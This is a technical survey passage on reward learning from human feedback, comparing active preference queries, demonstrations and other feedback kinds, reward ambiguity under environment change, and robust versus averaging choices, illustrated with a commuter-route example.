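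A noisy expert may have to answer the same question several times. At β = 5 and a gap of 0.1, the learner needs about 43 answers for the majority answer to be right with 95 per cent probability. Halving the gap roughly quadruples that number. The learner should therefore concentrate its questions on the close pairs, but it doesn't know in advance which pairs are close.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes a rule for this. The paper applies it to a set of language model prompts, each with two responses, where the learner has to predict which response people prefer in every pair. The learner describes each pair by d features, so an answer about one pair can help with others. It keeps an estimate of the difference in value between the two responses in each pair, along with a margin of error.

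Many earlier methods have the expert compare the pair with the largest margin of error. Zhao and Jun object that this can waste questions. If the estimated difference between two responses is 3 and the margin is 2, the true difference is between 1 and 5, so the order is already clear. If the estimate is 0.1 and the margin is 0.5, either response could still be better. Zhao and Jun instead subtract the size of the estimate from the margin and choose the pair with the largest result, which here is the second pair.

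They compare the two approaches on an artificial problem with d unrelated pairs. All but one have a difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. A method that reduces every margin equally needs on the order of d/ε² questions, because it treats each pair as if it were the hardest. Their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 questions against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage would be smaller if many pairs were close.

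For a more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun bound the number of questions in terms of the particular problem's difficulty, and show that the bound's main term is within a constant factor of what any reliable method needs. That factor depends on how one-sided the answers are. If answers on the clearest pair split 99.3% to 0.7%, the factor is at most 19, but if they split 99.995% to 0.005%, it can reach about 2,750. The guarantee is therefore weak for a nearly perfect expert, even though a single answer from that expert usually settles the order of a pair.

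### Measuring the gaps

The learner also needs fewer answers to measure the gap between two options when they are close in value. Suppose the commuter has β = 5 and the learner wants to know each gap to within 0.02, with 95 per cent confidence. For A and B, with a true gap of 0.1, it needs about 1,600 answers. For B and C, with a gap of 0.9, it needs about 35,000, because the commuter almost always says B and the learner has to estimate how rare the exceptions are. If there were a route D worth 0.45, the learner could compare B with D and D with C and add the two gaps, which would take about 18,000 answers in total.

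Drago and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. The ideal list of questions forms a chain, comparing each option with the one just below it in value. The learner doesn't know the order in advance, so it starts with all pairs, asks the expert about each in turn, and drops those whose answers are too one-sided to belong in a good chain. Let V be the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the chain, where p is the probability that the expert prefers the first option of a pair. V reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when every pair is a tie. The upper bound on the number of questions grows with 1/V², so a single lopsided pair can make it much larger.

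Drago and colleagues find this result counterintuitive, since a strong preference would seem to tell the learner more than a weak one, and they suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. A strong preference is better for learning the order of two options, because one answer is enough. It is a problem only when the learner infers the size of the gap between them from how often the expert makes mistakes.

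This also limits what the learner can find out from direct comparisons by the commuter with β = 100. She will say that B is better than A about once in 22,000 questions, as often as she takes B in demonstrations. Her answers reveal the order at once but make the size of the gap between A and B no easier to measure. Gambles solve this problem too. If the learner offers B against a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C, the two options are nearly tied, so even her answers will vary.

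### Asking only what the task needs

A learner that only has to act well can skip most of these questions. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) note that human feedback is expensive, and that OpenAI trained its InstructGPT language model with only about 30,000 pieces of feedback. That is fewer than the 35,000 answers it took to measure one gap above.

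The learner meets a new situation in each round and must choose an action. It keeps every description of the expert's preferences that fits the answers so far and works out the best action under each. If the same action is best under all of them, the learner takes it without asking. Otherwise it picks from the actions that could still be best and asks the expert to compare them. At first it picks at random. Once its possible losses have grown large enough, it favours the actions that look best.

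With the three routes, this learner stops asking once it is confident that A is best, so it may never find out how B compares with C. When the bridge closes, either B or C could be best, so it asks then. It requests only the information it needs, but the expert has to be available on the day of the closure. A learner that must later act alone would have to ask beforehand. Zhao and Jun object to judging learners only by their best choice because a learner may know the best of three responses and still be unable to rank the other two.

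Sekhari and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the value lost through wrong actions grows no faster than the smaller of √T and d/Δ, and the number of questions no faster than the smaller of T and d²/Δ². These bounds leave out logarithmic factors and the number of actions. Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other, and the *eluder dimension* d measures the length of the longest series of situations in which earlier answers don't predict the next one. The researchers also show that no method with the same worst-case guarantee on losses can improve these bounds' dependence on Δ and T by more than logarithmic factors.

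Their second algorithm applies this to tasks with several steps, where the learner can do better than the expert. The expert compares two actions by considering what would happen if it took each one once and then carried on as usual. Suppose a commuter with reward 1 always takes B out of habit but says, when asked, that A is better. A learner that copies her gets 0.9, and one that follows her answers gets 1. In general, each step has a best possible gain from changing the expert's action once and then carrying on as usual. The bound on the learner's loss relative to the expert falls by the sum of these gains over the steps the learner takes. Asking the expert what it would do in each state doesn't give the same guarantee, because an expert like the commuter would keep answering B.

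The learner can still miss improvements that require two changes at once. Suppose a road over the hill leads to a ferry, and taking both is worth 1. The commuter never takes the ferry. If she took the hill road, she would drive around the lake instead, so the hill road is worth 0.2 to her. Her usual road through the valley is worth 0.5. If the learner asks her to compare the two roads, she will truthfully recommend the valley, and the learner won't go on to ask about the ferry.

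## Where the views part: does the remaining ambiguity matter for the task?

Someone building a learner to copy the expert can reasonably call the ambiguity harmless, because the learner's behavior doesn't depend on how B compares with C. People who want the reward itself want to use it when the bridge closes and the choice between B and C matters. Both sides agree about which rewards fit the data, but they have different uses in mind.

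### A test for harmless ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. They describe the data by a function f, which takes a reward and returns the data that an expert with this reward would produce, given unlimited observation. A second function g describes the use. It takes a reward and returns whatever the learner needs, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when, for the true reward R* and every other reward R′,

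$$f(R')=f(R^*)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R')=g(R^*).$$

Each function groups together the rewards that give the same result. The data are sufficient if every group of f lies inside a single group of g. Leaving ties aside, an optimal expert's choice among the three routes sorts the cube of candidate rewards into three groups, according to whether A, B or C is best. Choosing a route while the bridge is open requires exactly these three groups, so the data are sufficient. Choosing one after it closes requires separating the rewards that put B above C from those that put C above B. This splits the group where A is best in half, with reward 1 on one side and reward 2 on the other, so the data are not sufficient. If the expert had always taken B, this problem would not arise, since B would be better than C under every reward that fits.

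The same relation also compares sources of data with each other, so Skalse and colleagues can place sources and uses in a single ordering. The reward is at the top, because everything else follows from it. The values of actions come lower, and a noisy expert's policy lower still, because anyone who knows the values can compute the policy. Since lower levels cannot recover information lost above them, if the values of actions are too ambiguous for some use, so is any policy computed from them.

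Recordings of an optimal expert are near the bottom of the ordering. They reveal little about the reward, but for the same reason a learner needs to know little about it to behave optimally. Almost every source in the ordering, except error-free comparisons, is therefore good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

Even in the expert's own environment, this result depends on two conditions. The first is that the expert uses every optimal action. Otherwise the constant reward still fits the demonstrations, and a program that plans with it may take any route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* warns that a solver may return such a reward because of how it breaks ties. Wrongly assuming that the expert uses every optimal action does little harm, since the learner only overlooks a route as good as A.

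The result also assumes that the learner's program finds an optimal policy, and Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often doesn't. Suppose reward 1 is true and the program plans with reward 2. If the program doesn't find the bridge, it chooses C, which is worth nothing under reward 1. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, which takes much more information than finding the best one.

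### When actions have new effects

Skalse and colleagues also prove a theorem about transfer, which supports the people who worry about the closed bridge. Take the true reward R₁, an old environment and a new one. Choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action, however absurd. The theorem guarantees a second reward R₂ with two properties:

- In the old environment, every action has the same expected reward under R₂ as under R₁.
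- In the new environment, every action whose effects have changed has the expected reward L(s, a) under R₂.

Since choices depend only on expected rewards, the old data can't distinguish R₁ from R₂.

The proof treats each state and action separately. The unknowns are the rewards for each possible next state, which must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old expected reward and one for the new. The coefficients in each equation are the probabilities of the next states. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

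Take again the action that leads to B or C with equal probability and has an expected reward of 1, and let the probability of B rise to 0.9. Here are three rewards that fit the old data equally well:

| Reward for reaching B | Reward for reaching C | Expected reward, old | Expected reward, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 124.75 | −122.75 | 1 | 100 |
| −125.25 | 127.25 | 1 | −100 |

The theorem is less surprising when each action has only one possible outcome. In the demonstrations, a commuter who headed for the bridge always got across. Now the same action leads to a detour that nobody has ever observed, so any reward for the detour is consistent with the demonstrations.

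Skalse and colleagues conclude that data of this kind are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer. Their conclusion is sound, but the theorem relies on very large rewards when the environment changes only slightly. If the probability of reaching B rises from 0.5 to 0.51, an expected reward of 100 requires rewards of 4,951 and −4,949. If the learner knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 2, the new expected reward must lie between 0.98 and 1.02. Small differences can still add up over many steps, but with such bounds a small change poses much less risk than the theorem suggests.

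The theorem also relies on letting the reward depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, changing an action's effects can't change its expected reward, and the values of all actions determine the reward exactly. A noisy expert's policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping.

Shaping can still do harm in a new environment. Take the three places with free movement and γ = 0.9, where steps to A, B and C earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and give C a potential of 10. Trying to go from A to C now earns 9, and shaping subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving C, which cancels the 9 after one step of discounting. Suppose a barrier then blocks the road to C, and anyone who tries it stays in A. A learner that attaches rewards to places and actions will try that road forever, because each attempt earns 9 and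 it never reaches C, where it would face the penalty for leaving. It expects a return of 90, but under the true reward it gets 0, while staying in A would have earned 10.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the place would rule out this mistake. The requirement wouldn't help a learner that has watched an optimal expert, though, because rewards 1 and 2 already meet it. The old data permit almost any behaviour in the new environment because rewards are allowed to depend on the next state, but transfer can fail even without that dependence.

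Ruling out such rewards also assumes something about the expert. Someone who buys a lottery ticket cares about the result of the draw as well as the purchase. A single reward value for buying the ticket describes this person's behaviour perfectly as long as the odds stay fixed, but becomes wrong when the odds improve.

### How much the learner can lose

Skalse and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. Adding a single reward to the feasible set can change the result from yes to no, even if the answer it leads to is almost as good as the others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the possible loss instead.

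They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison, or a statement such as "this step is worth 80 per cent of that whole trip". They also add a new kind, in which the expert watches recordings of two other drivers and says which one drives better. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set 𝓡.

A use consists of a set X of things the learner can choose and a loss L(r, x) for choosing x when r is the true reward. For planning in a new environment, x is a policy and the loss is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. For imitation, x is also a policy, but the loss is the difference between its return and the expert's. In other uses, x is a number or a whole reward function.

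Lazzati and Metelli propose to choose the x whose largest possible loss is smallest, and they call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the use:

$$\mathcal I=\min_{x\in X}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;L(r,x).$$

Most existing methods pick some reward that fits and act as if it were true, without estimating how badly they could perform if it is wrong. Some imitation methods are an exception. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they look for a policy that collects as much of each feature on average as the expert does. This minimises a worst-case loss over all weighted sums of those features.

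While the bridge is open, the record of mornings on A has an uninformativeness of 0, because A is optimal under every reward that fits the record. If the feasible set contains the constant reward, the yes-or-no test fails, because every route is optimal under that reward and so the answers differ. The uninformativeness is still 0, since the learner can take A without risk.

Now close the bridge, and suppose that only rewards 1 and 2 are possible. Add a fourth route, D, which is worth 0.6 under both:

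| Choice | Loss under reward 1 | Loss under reward 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B or C by a coin toss | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

D is the robust choice, but it is best under neither reward, so a learner that guesses a reward and plans with it will never take D. The coin toss limits the loss only on average. On any given morning it loses the commuter either 0.9 or nothing, while taking D never loses them more than 0.3.

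The original record leaves many more rewards possible than these two. If the learner allows every reward between 0 and 1 that ranks A first and knows only that D is worth 0.6, the largest losses are 1 for choosing B or C, 0.6 for the coin toss and 0.4 for D. The coin toss does worse than before because B and C may now both be worthless.

Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three options, whose rewards are either (1, 0, 0) or (1 − Δ, 1, 0). If Δ is small, the first option is safe even though it may not be the best. They recommend an equal mix of the first two options, which seems to be a slip, because that mix loses 0.5 if the first set of rewards is the true one. The mix with the smallest worst-case loss takes the first option with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and loses at most Δ/(1 + Δ), or about 0.09 when Δ is 0.1.

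Some learners have to return a reward function before anyone knows exactly how it will be used. The robust choice is the *Chebyshev centre* of the feasible set, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any reward in the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that this centre can lie outside the feasible set, and as far as they know, nobody had looked for a reward there before. In one of their examples, three options are worth either (1, 0, 0.5) or (0, 1, 0.5). The robust reward makes the third option strictly best, while a weighted average of the two candidates can at most tie it with the others.

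If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, a robust choice can at best halve the worst error of an arbitrary guess. Losses from planning don't behave like distances, so the improvement can be greater. When the bridge is closed, D reduces the largest loss from 0.9 to 0.3. When it is open, a learner that picks the constant reward may take a worthless route, while the robust choice has no loss.

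### An algorithm for one kind of question

No single method can compute the robust choice efficiently for every use. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, *Rob-ReL*, estimates how much better one policy is than another for an expert whose reward is unknown. It accepts demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories or between policies.

Rob-ReL first uses recordings to estimate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. It also explores the environments in which the experts gave demonstrations, to learn the effects of actions there. It then searches the feasible set for the reward that makes the difference in return as large as possible, and for the one that makes it as small as possible. The search alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for breaking the constraints. If the largest difference is M and the smallest is m, the algorithm returns

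$$\hat x=\frac{M+m}{2},\qquad \hat{\mathcal I}=\frac{M-m}{2}.$$

The midpoint is the robust answer because any other number is further from one of the two ends.

For example, suppose the learner wants to know how much better B is than C. After the mornings on A, the difference can be anything from −1 to 1, so the learner answers 0 and could be wrong by at most 1. If the commuter then says that B is at least as good as C, the range shrinks to 0 to 1. The answer becomes 0.5, and the largest possible error falls to 0.5.

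Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of recordings Rob-ReL needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error permitted on top of the unavoidable error. The proof requires some reward that satisfies every constraint strictly, with some slack left over. No reward can do this if a constraint requires the expert to be exactly optimal, because no policy can do better than optimal. The guarantee therefore applies only if the learner allows each demonstrator to fall at least slightly short of optimal.

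The Rob-ReL experiment simulates a three-lane road where a driver called Alice may pass a ball (worth 0.7 to her), a square (0.1), a triangle (0.2) or nothing (0). The learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps. The true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by up to 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the feasible set could be off by up to 1.64.

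The estimate was off by only 0.19, but the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the feedback did not show which policy Alice prefers. The range did give the learner a measure of its uncertainty, which an arbitrary guess would not have provided. The experiment used exact policies and dynamics and had only three unknown rewards, so it illustrates the method without testing it on realistic data. A version for the 2026 ICLR conference, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, includes simulations intended to show how the algorithm performs.

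### Averages, centres and the price of caution

Critics of worst-case choices include the same two researchers, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), who object in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that such choices can be overly conservative and hard to compute. For planning, finding the worst reward means maximising a convex function, which in general has no efficient solution.

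They also object that the result depends on how the learner bounds the rewards. Without bounds, the largest loss is infinite for every choice, and different bounds can favour different choices. In the example where D is known to be worth 0.6, D was the robust route when rewards were between 0 and 1. If the other routes may be worth up to 10, D can lose up to 9.4 and the coin toss at most 5. The robust learner then tosses the coin, even though the commuter's behaviour is the same.

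The alternative is to minimise the average loss, as Ramachandran and Amir do with a Bayesian prior. To do this, the learner can average all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, weighted by their probability, and plan with the result. This works because the loss is the best possible return minus the return of the learner's policy. The best possible return doesn't depend on the learner's choice, and the return of a given policy is linear in the reward. If the weights are equal, the average reward is the *centroid* of the feasible set.

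For the three routes, the centroid of the rewards that rank A first is (0.75, 0.375, 0.375). Averaging rewards that make A best gives a reward that also makes A best, so the centroid always fits the expert's choice, unlike some Chebyshev centres. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a related idea to choose one reward from its feasible set. But the centroid gives B and C the same reward, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

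Lazzati and Metelli show that giving all rewards equal weight makes some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. In the example of three places in a row, let each move be one step and γ = 0.5. If all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that an optimal expert heads for the middle place from everywhere is 1/3, while the chance that it stays put at both ends and moves from the middle to A is only 1/12. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make all deterministic policies equally likely, and derive formulas for the resulting centroids.

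Their correction matters less if the learner knows the expert's whole policy, because the learner then compares only rewards that fit this policy, and the policy's prior probability cancels out. It matters more for states the expert never visited, where the learner has to average over what the expert might have done.

Averaging has an advantage when the learner has good evidence about which rewards are plausible. Suppose only rewards 1 and 2 are possible, and a survey of other commuters gives reward 1 a probability of 0.9. B then loses 0.09 on average, while D loses 0.3 under either reward. A robust learner still takes D, and would even if reward 2 had a probability of one in a million. An averaging learner switches from D to B once the probability of reward 1 exceeds two thirds. Without evidence beyond the mornings on A, the averaging learner's choice between B and D depends entirely on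 the prior.

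## Where the views part: what comparisons add in experiments

When the bridge closes, one answer comparing B and C helps the learner more than watching the commuter take A on ten thousand mornings. But in several experiments, learners gained more from one demonstration than from ten comparisons. These results are compatible because the experiments use longer tasks, in which one demonstration contains many choices, and the learner starts with no information. At the closed bridge, the learner has already learned all it can from watching the commuter.

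### Four kinds of feedback in one grid

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The first test uses a small grid of white and grey squares, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features, one for each colour. Because the scale of the weights doesn't matter, the rewards that fit the feedback form a wedge of a disc, and the wedge's share of the disc measures the ambiguity. A simulated teacher that knows the true reward gives all the feedback and makes no mistakes.

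| Feedback | What the learner infers | Ambiguity left by 1 to 20 items | Ambiguity left by unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Each action shown is at least as good as any other in that state | Least | Third least |
| Comparison | The chosen trajectory is at least as good as the other | Second least | Least |
| Correction | The corrected trajectory is at least as good as the robot's own from the same start | Third least | Second least |
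| Emergency stop | Standing still is at least as good as carrying on | Most | Most |

For the limited budgets, the researchers drew 100 random sets of feedback of each size. A single demonstration already reduced the wedge to a sliver, and further ones hardly changed it. Comparisons left a much wider wedge at first and came close to demonstrations only at 15 items or more. With corrections and emergency stops, the wedge largely stopped shrinking while it was still wide.

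In the measurements by Larian and colleagues, demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget up to 20. These results don't show comparisons overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, although the researchers write that they do. Comparisons left a smaller region than demonstrations only in the calculation for unlimited feedback, where the comparisons add up to a full ranking of all trajectories.

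A robotics study from the same laboratory shows how much feedback "unlimited" can mean. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues simulated three million comparisons in a grid of six squares. For demonstrations, they used the best route from each of the five squares where the robot can start, and checked each route against 100 random alternatives. The comparisons left a smaller range of possible rewards. This result shows how much each source can eventually reveal, but not which reveals more for the same effort, because there were three million comparisons and only five demonstrations. More demonstrations would have added little, since the expert had already shown a best route from every starting square. Checking those routes against more alternatives might have ruled out a few more rewards.

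### How much one demonstration can carry

The main argument against relying on comparisons is that each one carries little information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a choice between two options gives the learner at most one bit.

Suppose a commute passes ten junctions with two roads at each, which makes 1,024 possible routes. If every route is equally likely to be the best, one drive by an optimal expert identifies the best route and so provides ten bits of information. A learner that can only ask which of two routes is better would need at least ten answers to learn as much.

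Suppose an optimal expert chooses among routes A, B and C, and the learner considers every ranking of them equally likely. The first drive reveals the best route, which provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. If that route is A, a second drive from the same starting point adds no information, but asking the expert to compare B and C adds one bit. Demonstrations from an optimal expert therefore provide more information per item than comparisons but stop adding information sooner, after which even a one-bit answer is more useful than another demonstration.

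Many comparisons don't carry a full bit either. If the learner is already 90 per cent sure of the answer, it gains only 0.47 bits on average from asking. Pairs drawn at random are often this predictable, so an experiment with random comparisons underestimates how much a learner could learn from well-chosen ones.

### Random questions and chosen ones

In a 2020 experiment, Jeon and colleagues let the learner choose which feedback to request. They used eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, four for training and four for testing, and a reward with one weight each for red, green and blue. In each round, the learner could request a demonstration for one of ten start-goal pairs in each training grid, or a comparison between two trajectories. It picked the request that it expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. The researchers ran ten rounds for each of 50 true rewards and averaged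 the results.

The learner that requested only demonstrations learned quickly at first and then almost stopped. The one that requested only comparisons learned more slowly but got further. A third learner, which could request either, began with demonstrations and later switched to comparisons. Compared with the demonstrations-only learner, it ended with fewer possible rewards, which were closer together, and had lower average and worst losses in the test grids. It got there in fewer rounds than the comparisons-only learner.

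The third learner switched to comparisons even though its rule favoured demonstrations a little. The rule scored a demonstration by the average number of rewards it would leave possible, and a comparison by the worst case, which is never smaller than the average.

Every learner received one item per round, and neither the demonstrations nor the answers contained mistakes, so the third learner's advantage over the first can't come from extra items or from correcting mistakes in the demonstrations. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that comparisons remove ambiguity that demonstrations leave, though it tested only simulated experts and a reward with three weights.

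In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, comparisons overtook demonstrations within ten rounds, but in the 2026 grid they had not done so after twenty. Much of the difference is probably due to how the questions were chosen, since a well-chosen question can halve the remaining candidates, which is more than a random one usually removes. The grids and the number of weights also differed, so the results don't show that the questions explain the whole gap.

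The second half of the machine-teaching study also shows how much the choice of feedback matters. Larian and colleagues gave a teacher 50 layouts with the same reward and kept ten of them for testing. The teacher first selected layouts that together could produce every available constraint on the reward. It then added whichever item of feedback from those layouts contributed the most new constraints. The baseline used the same number of items, drawn at random across the layouts. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

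In a plain grid of 36 squares, selected feedback of any of the four kinds led to no loss in the test layouts, while random feedback of every kind left some loss. In a second set of layouts, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, selected feedback brought the loss close to zero. In one set of lava layouts that the researchers show in full, selected emergency stops left an average loss of 0.188, and the other three kinds left none.

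The ranking of the four kinds of feedback depends on the task. Emergency stops came last in the small grid, but in the lava layouts random stops did better than random comparisons. A teacher presses the stop button just as the robot is about to enter the lava, so every stop gives information about the most important part of the reward. Two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch lava, so most of the comparisons were uninformative.

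Across the two domains, the teacher needed an average of 4.9 layouts with demonstrations and 6.9 with comparisons. It may also have needed fewer items of feedback with demonstrations, because it keeps adding feedback until it has covered every constraint. The results therefore don't show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good when the learner gets the same amount of each. The teacher also knows the true reward, so it can choose comparisons based on the answers it will give, while a learner that asks a person has to choose its questions without knowing the answers.

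### Knowing more and acting better

In the robotics study, Larian and colleagues also followed a learner that updates its beliefs about the reward after each item of feedback. In a simulated grid, the learner received up to 15 demonstrations, or up to 40 comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. After each item, it calculated an upper limit on its loss that should hold with 95 per cent probability. The loss is scaled so that an optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. They averaged the results over twenty runs.

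The limit fell almost to zero after four demonstrations. With comparisons, it fell at first but was still clearly above zero at the end of the run, and with emergency stops it never settled. The learner reached a low loss sooner with corrections than with comparisons, even though comparisons had reduced its uncertainty about the reward more. The researchers suggest that corrections do well in tasks with a goal, where a better trajectory is usually one that reaches it.

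Corrections thus left more rewards possible but still produced better behaviour. Similarly, while the bridge is open, learning how B compares with C would reduce the learner's uncertainty without changing its route. The volume of the feasible set, which most of these experiments report, is therefore an unreliable guide to performance on any particular task. It is a better guide to how the learner might do in environments nobody has specified yet.

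Larian and colleagues also tested two rules for deciding when the learner has had enough feedback. One stops when the limit on the learner's loss is low, and the other stops when its uncertainty about the reward is low. They scored both with the F1 measure, which is 1 for a rule that never stops too early or misses the right moment. With demonstrations, the first rule scored 0.89 and the second 0.17. With comparisons, they scored 0.20 and 0.08, so both were poor at detecting when the learner had enough feedback. These scores are averages over many settings, and a well-tuned rule might do better.

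In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) describe a learner that asks a question only if it estimates that the answer would improve its next action by more than a threshold. On a simulated highway, this learner drove better and asked fewer questions than one that asked whenever it was unsure how good its best action was.

### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

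Two teams had already designed learners to use demonstrations before comparisons when Jeon and colleagues' learner arrived at that order by itself. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model for Atari games on human demonstrations, then refined it with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to robots, where human data is much harder to collect. Its learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It uses demonstrations to estimate the weights roughly, then asks for the comparisons that should rule out the most remaining possibilities.

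In simulation, they measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true ones. They then counted how many questions a learner without a demonstration needed to reach the same accuracy:

| Task | With one demonstration | Without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 questions | 30 questions |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 questions | 35 questions |
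| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 questions | 20 questions |

One demonstration thus saved between 10 and 25 questions, even though the learner chose its questions carefully. These figures measure speed, so they don't show that the learner with a demonstration would end up with a better reward if both learners could go on asking.

Bıyık and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, prove that collecting demonstrations first gives the learner the most information. The expert would give the same demonstration at any point, but the learner can choose its questions based on what it already knows. A learner that asks first uses some of its questions on matters the demonstration would have settled.

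Bıyık and colleagues also criticize choosing questions by how many candidates they remove. Suppose an autonomous car is learning its owner's preferred speed for merging, which could be anything from 20 to 30 miles per hour. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but she couldn't feel the difference, so she would answer at random and the car would learn nothing. If her liking for a speed falls off equally on either side of her favourite, asking about 22 and 28 splits the range at the same point and is much easier to answer. Their method therefore looks for questions whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence. They report that, in simulation and in two studies with people and a robot arm, it learned more efficiently than methods that used only one source or used the two in another order. Participants also preferred it.

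### When the demonstrator is the problem

More demonstrations don't always help. In Palan and colleagues' simulated arm task, the learner learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, though three were still better than none. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for an arm than for a car or a spacecraft. Three poor demonstrations led the learner to put more probability on the wrong weights, and it then needed more answers to correct this.

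Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well both ways. They then tested the learned rewards in differently arranged rooms.

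People judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they would rather use that method again. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. More information probably doesn't explain the gap, since the two methods did about equally well with a simulated teacher. Real people gave worse demonstrations than the simulation assumed, and many complained that the arm was hard to control with a keyboard.

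Ambiguity also played a part. In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal. Its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, which presumably did little harm in the training room. In one test room, the block stood closer to the robot, and under the learned reward, reaching the goal wasn't worth passing it. As in the closed-bridge example, only a new environment exposed the wrong weight. The study can't show how much of the advantage came from this and how much from clumsy demonstrations. Separating the two would have required a third condition with five demonstrations from a skilled operator.

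Another of their simulations comes closer to separating the causes. They kept the demonstration as one of the options in every question, so that the person ranked it against new trajectories, and whichever came first took its place in the next round. They tried this with the best and the worst of 100 demonstrations. The table shows how many questions the ordinary method needed to match ten questions of the new kind:

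| Task | Starting from the worst demonstration | Starting from the best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Far more than 25 | About 20 |
| Landing | About 20 | About 15 |

The new method helped more when the demonstration was bad, so part of its benefit comes from replacing a poor example. It also helped with good demonstrations, though some of that gain may come from the extra data. A ranking of three trajectories can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two. In a separate test, a learner gained as much from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five, which carry at most 2.3 bits each. This result is close to what the bit counts would lead us to expect.

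Demonstrations can mislead even when the demonstrator is skilled. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and others which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A learner that watches such a driver will become more confident in the wrong style with each demonstration. It can find out what she wants by showing her two drives and asking which she would rather have as a passenger, so comparisons are better here however much effort they take.

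Researchers can also combine the sources by ranking the demonstrations. Myers and colleagues describe two such methods from 2019. T-REX learns a reward from a ranking of imperfect demonstrations, and D-REX does so without asking an expert for the ranking. Suppose one commuter takes 50 minutes to get to work and another takes 40, and the learner knows that the second drive is better. If it copied the second driver, it would never get below 40 minutes, but from the ranking it may infer that shorter trips are better and find a 30-minute route that neither commuter has driven.

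This kind of gain requires imperfect demonstrators and a learner that extends the pattern in the right direction. If the second commuter was faster because she ran red lights, the learner may assign even higher reward to running more of them.

### What each source costs

A demonstration is worthwhile if it takes less time than the questions it saves. In the simulated arm task, the first demonstration saved ten questions. The user study's designers treated four extra demonstrations as equivalent to 15 questions, so each later demonstration saves, very roughly, slightly less than four. If a question takes one minute, the first demonstration is worthwhile if it takes less than ten minutes, and each of the next few if it takes less than four. These figures assume demonstrations as good as the simulated ones, so they are too high for someone who struggles with the controls.

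The computer in this study needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting, and several people complained about it. Participants preferred the results of the method with comparisons but didn't find it any easier to use than the one with demonstrations. Choosing from a list of questions prepared in advance would cut the waiting, but the learner couldn't tailor each question as closely to the previous answers. To limit the burden on people, Bıyık and colleagues have their learner stop asking when the expected benefit of another answer is smaller than the burden of giving it.

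The calculation changes when people perform the task anyway, because recording them takes none of their time. The Google Maps reward, for example, was learned from 110 million trips that travellers were already making. A learner with data like this can use every available demonstration, however many comparisons each one is worth, and save its questions for options that the travellers never choose.

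## Where the views part: can the assumed model of the human be trusted?

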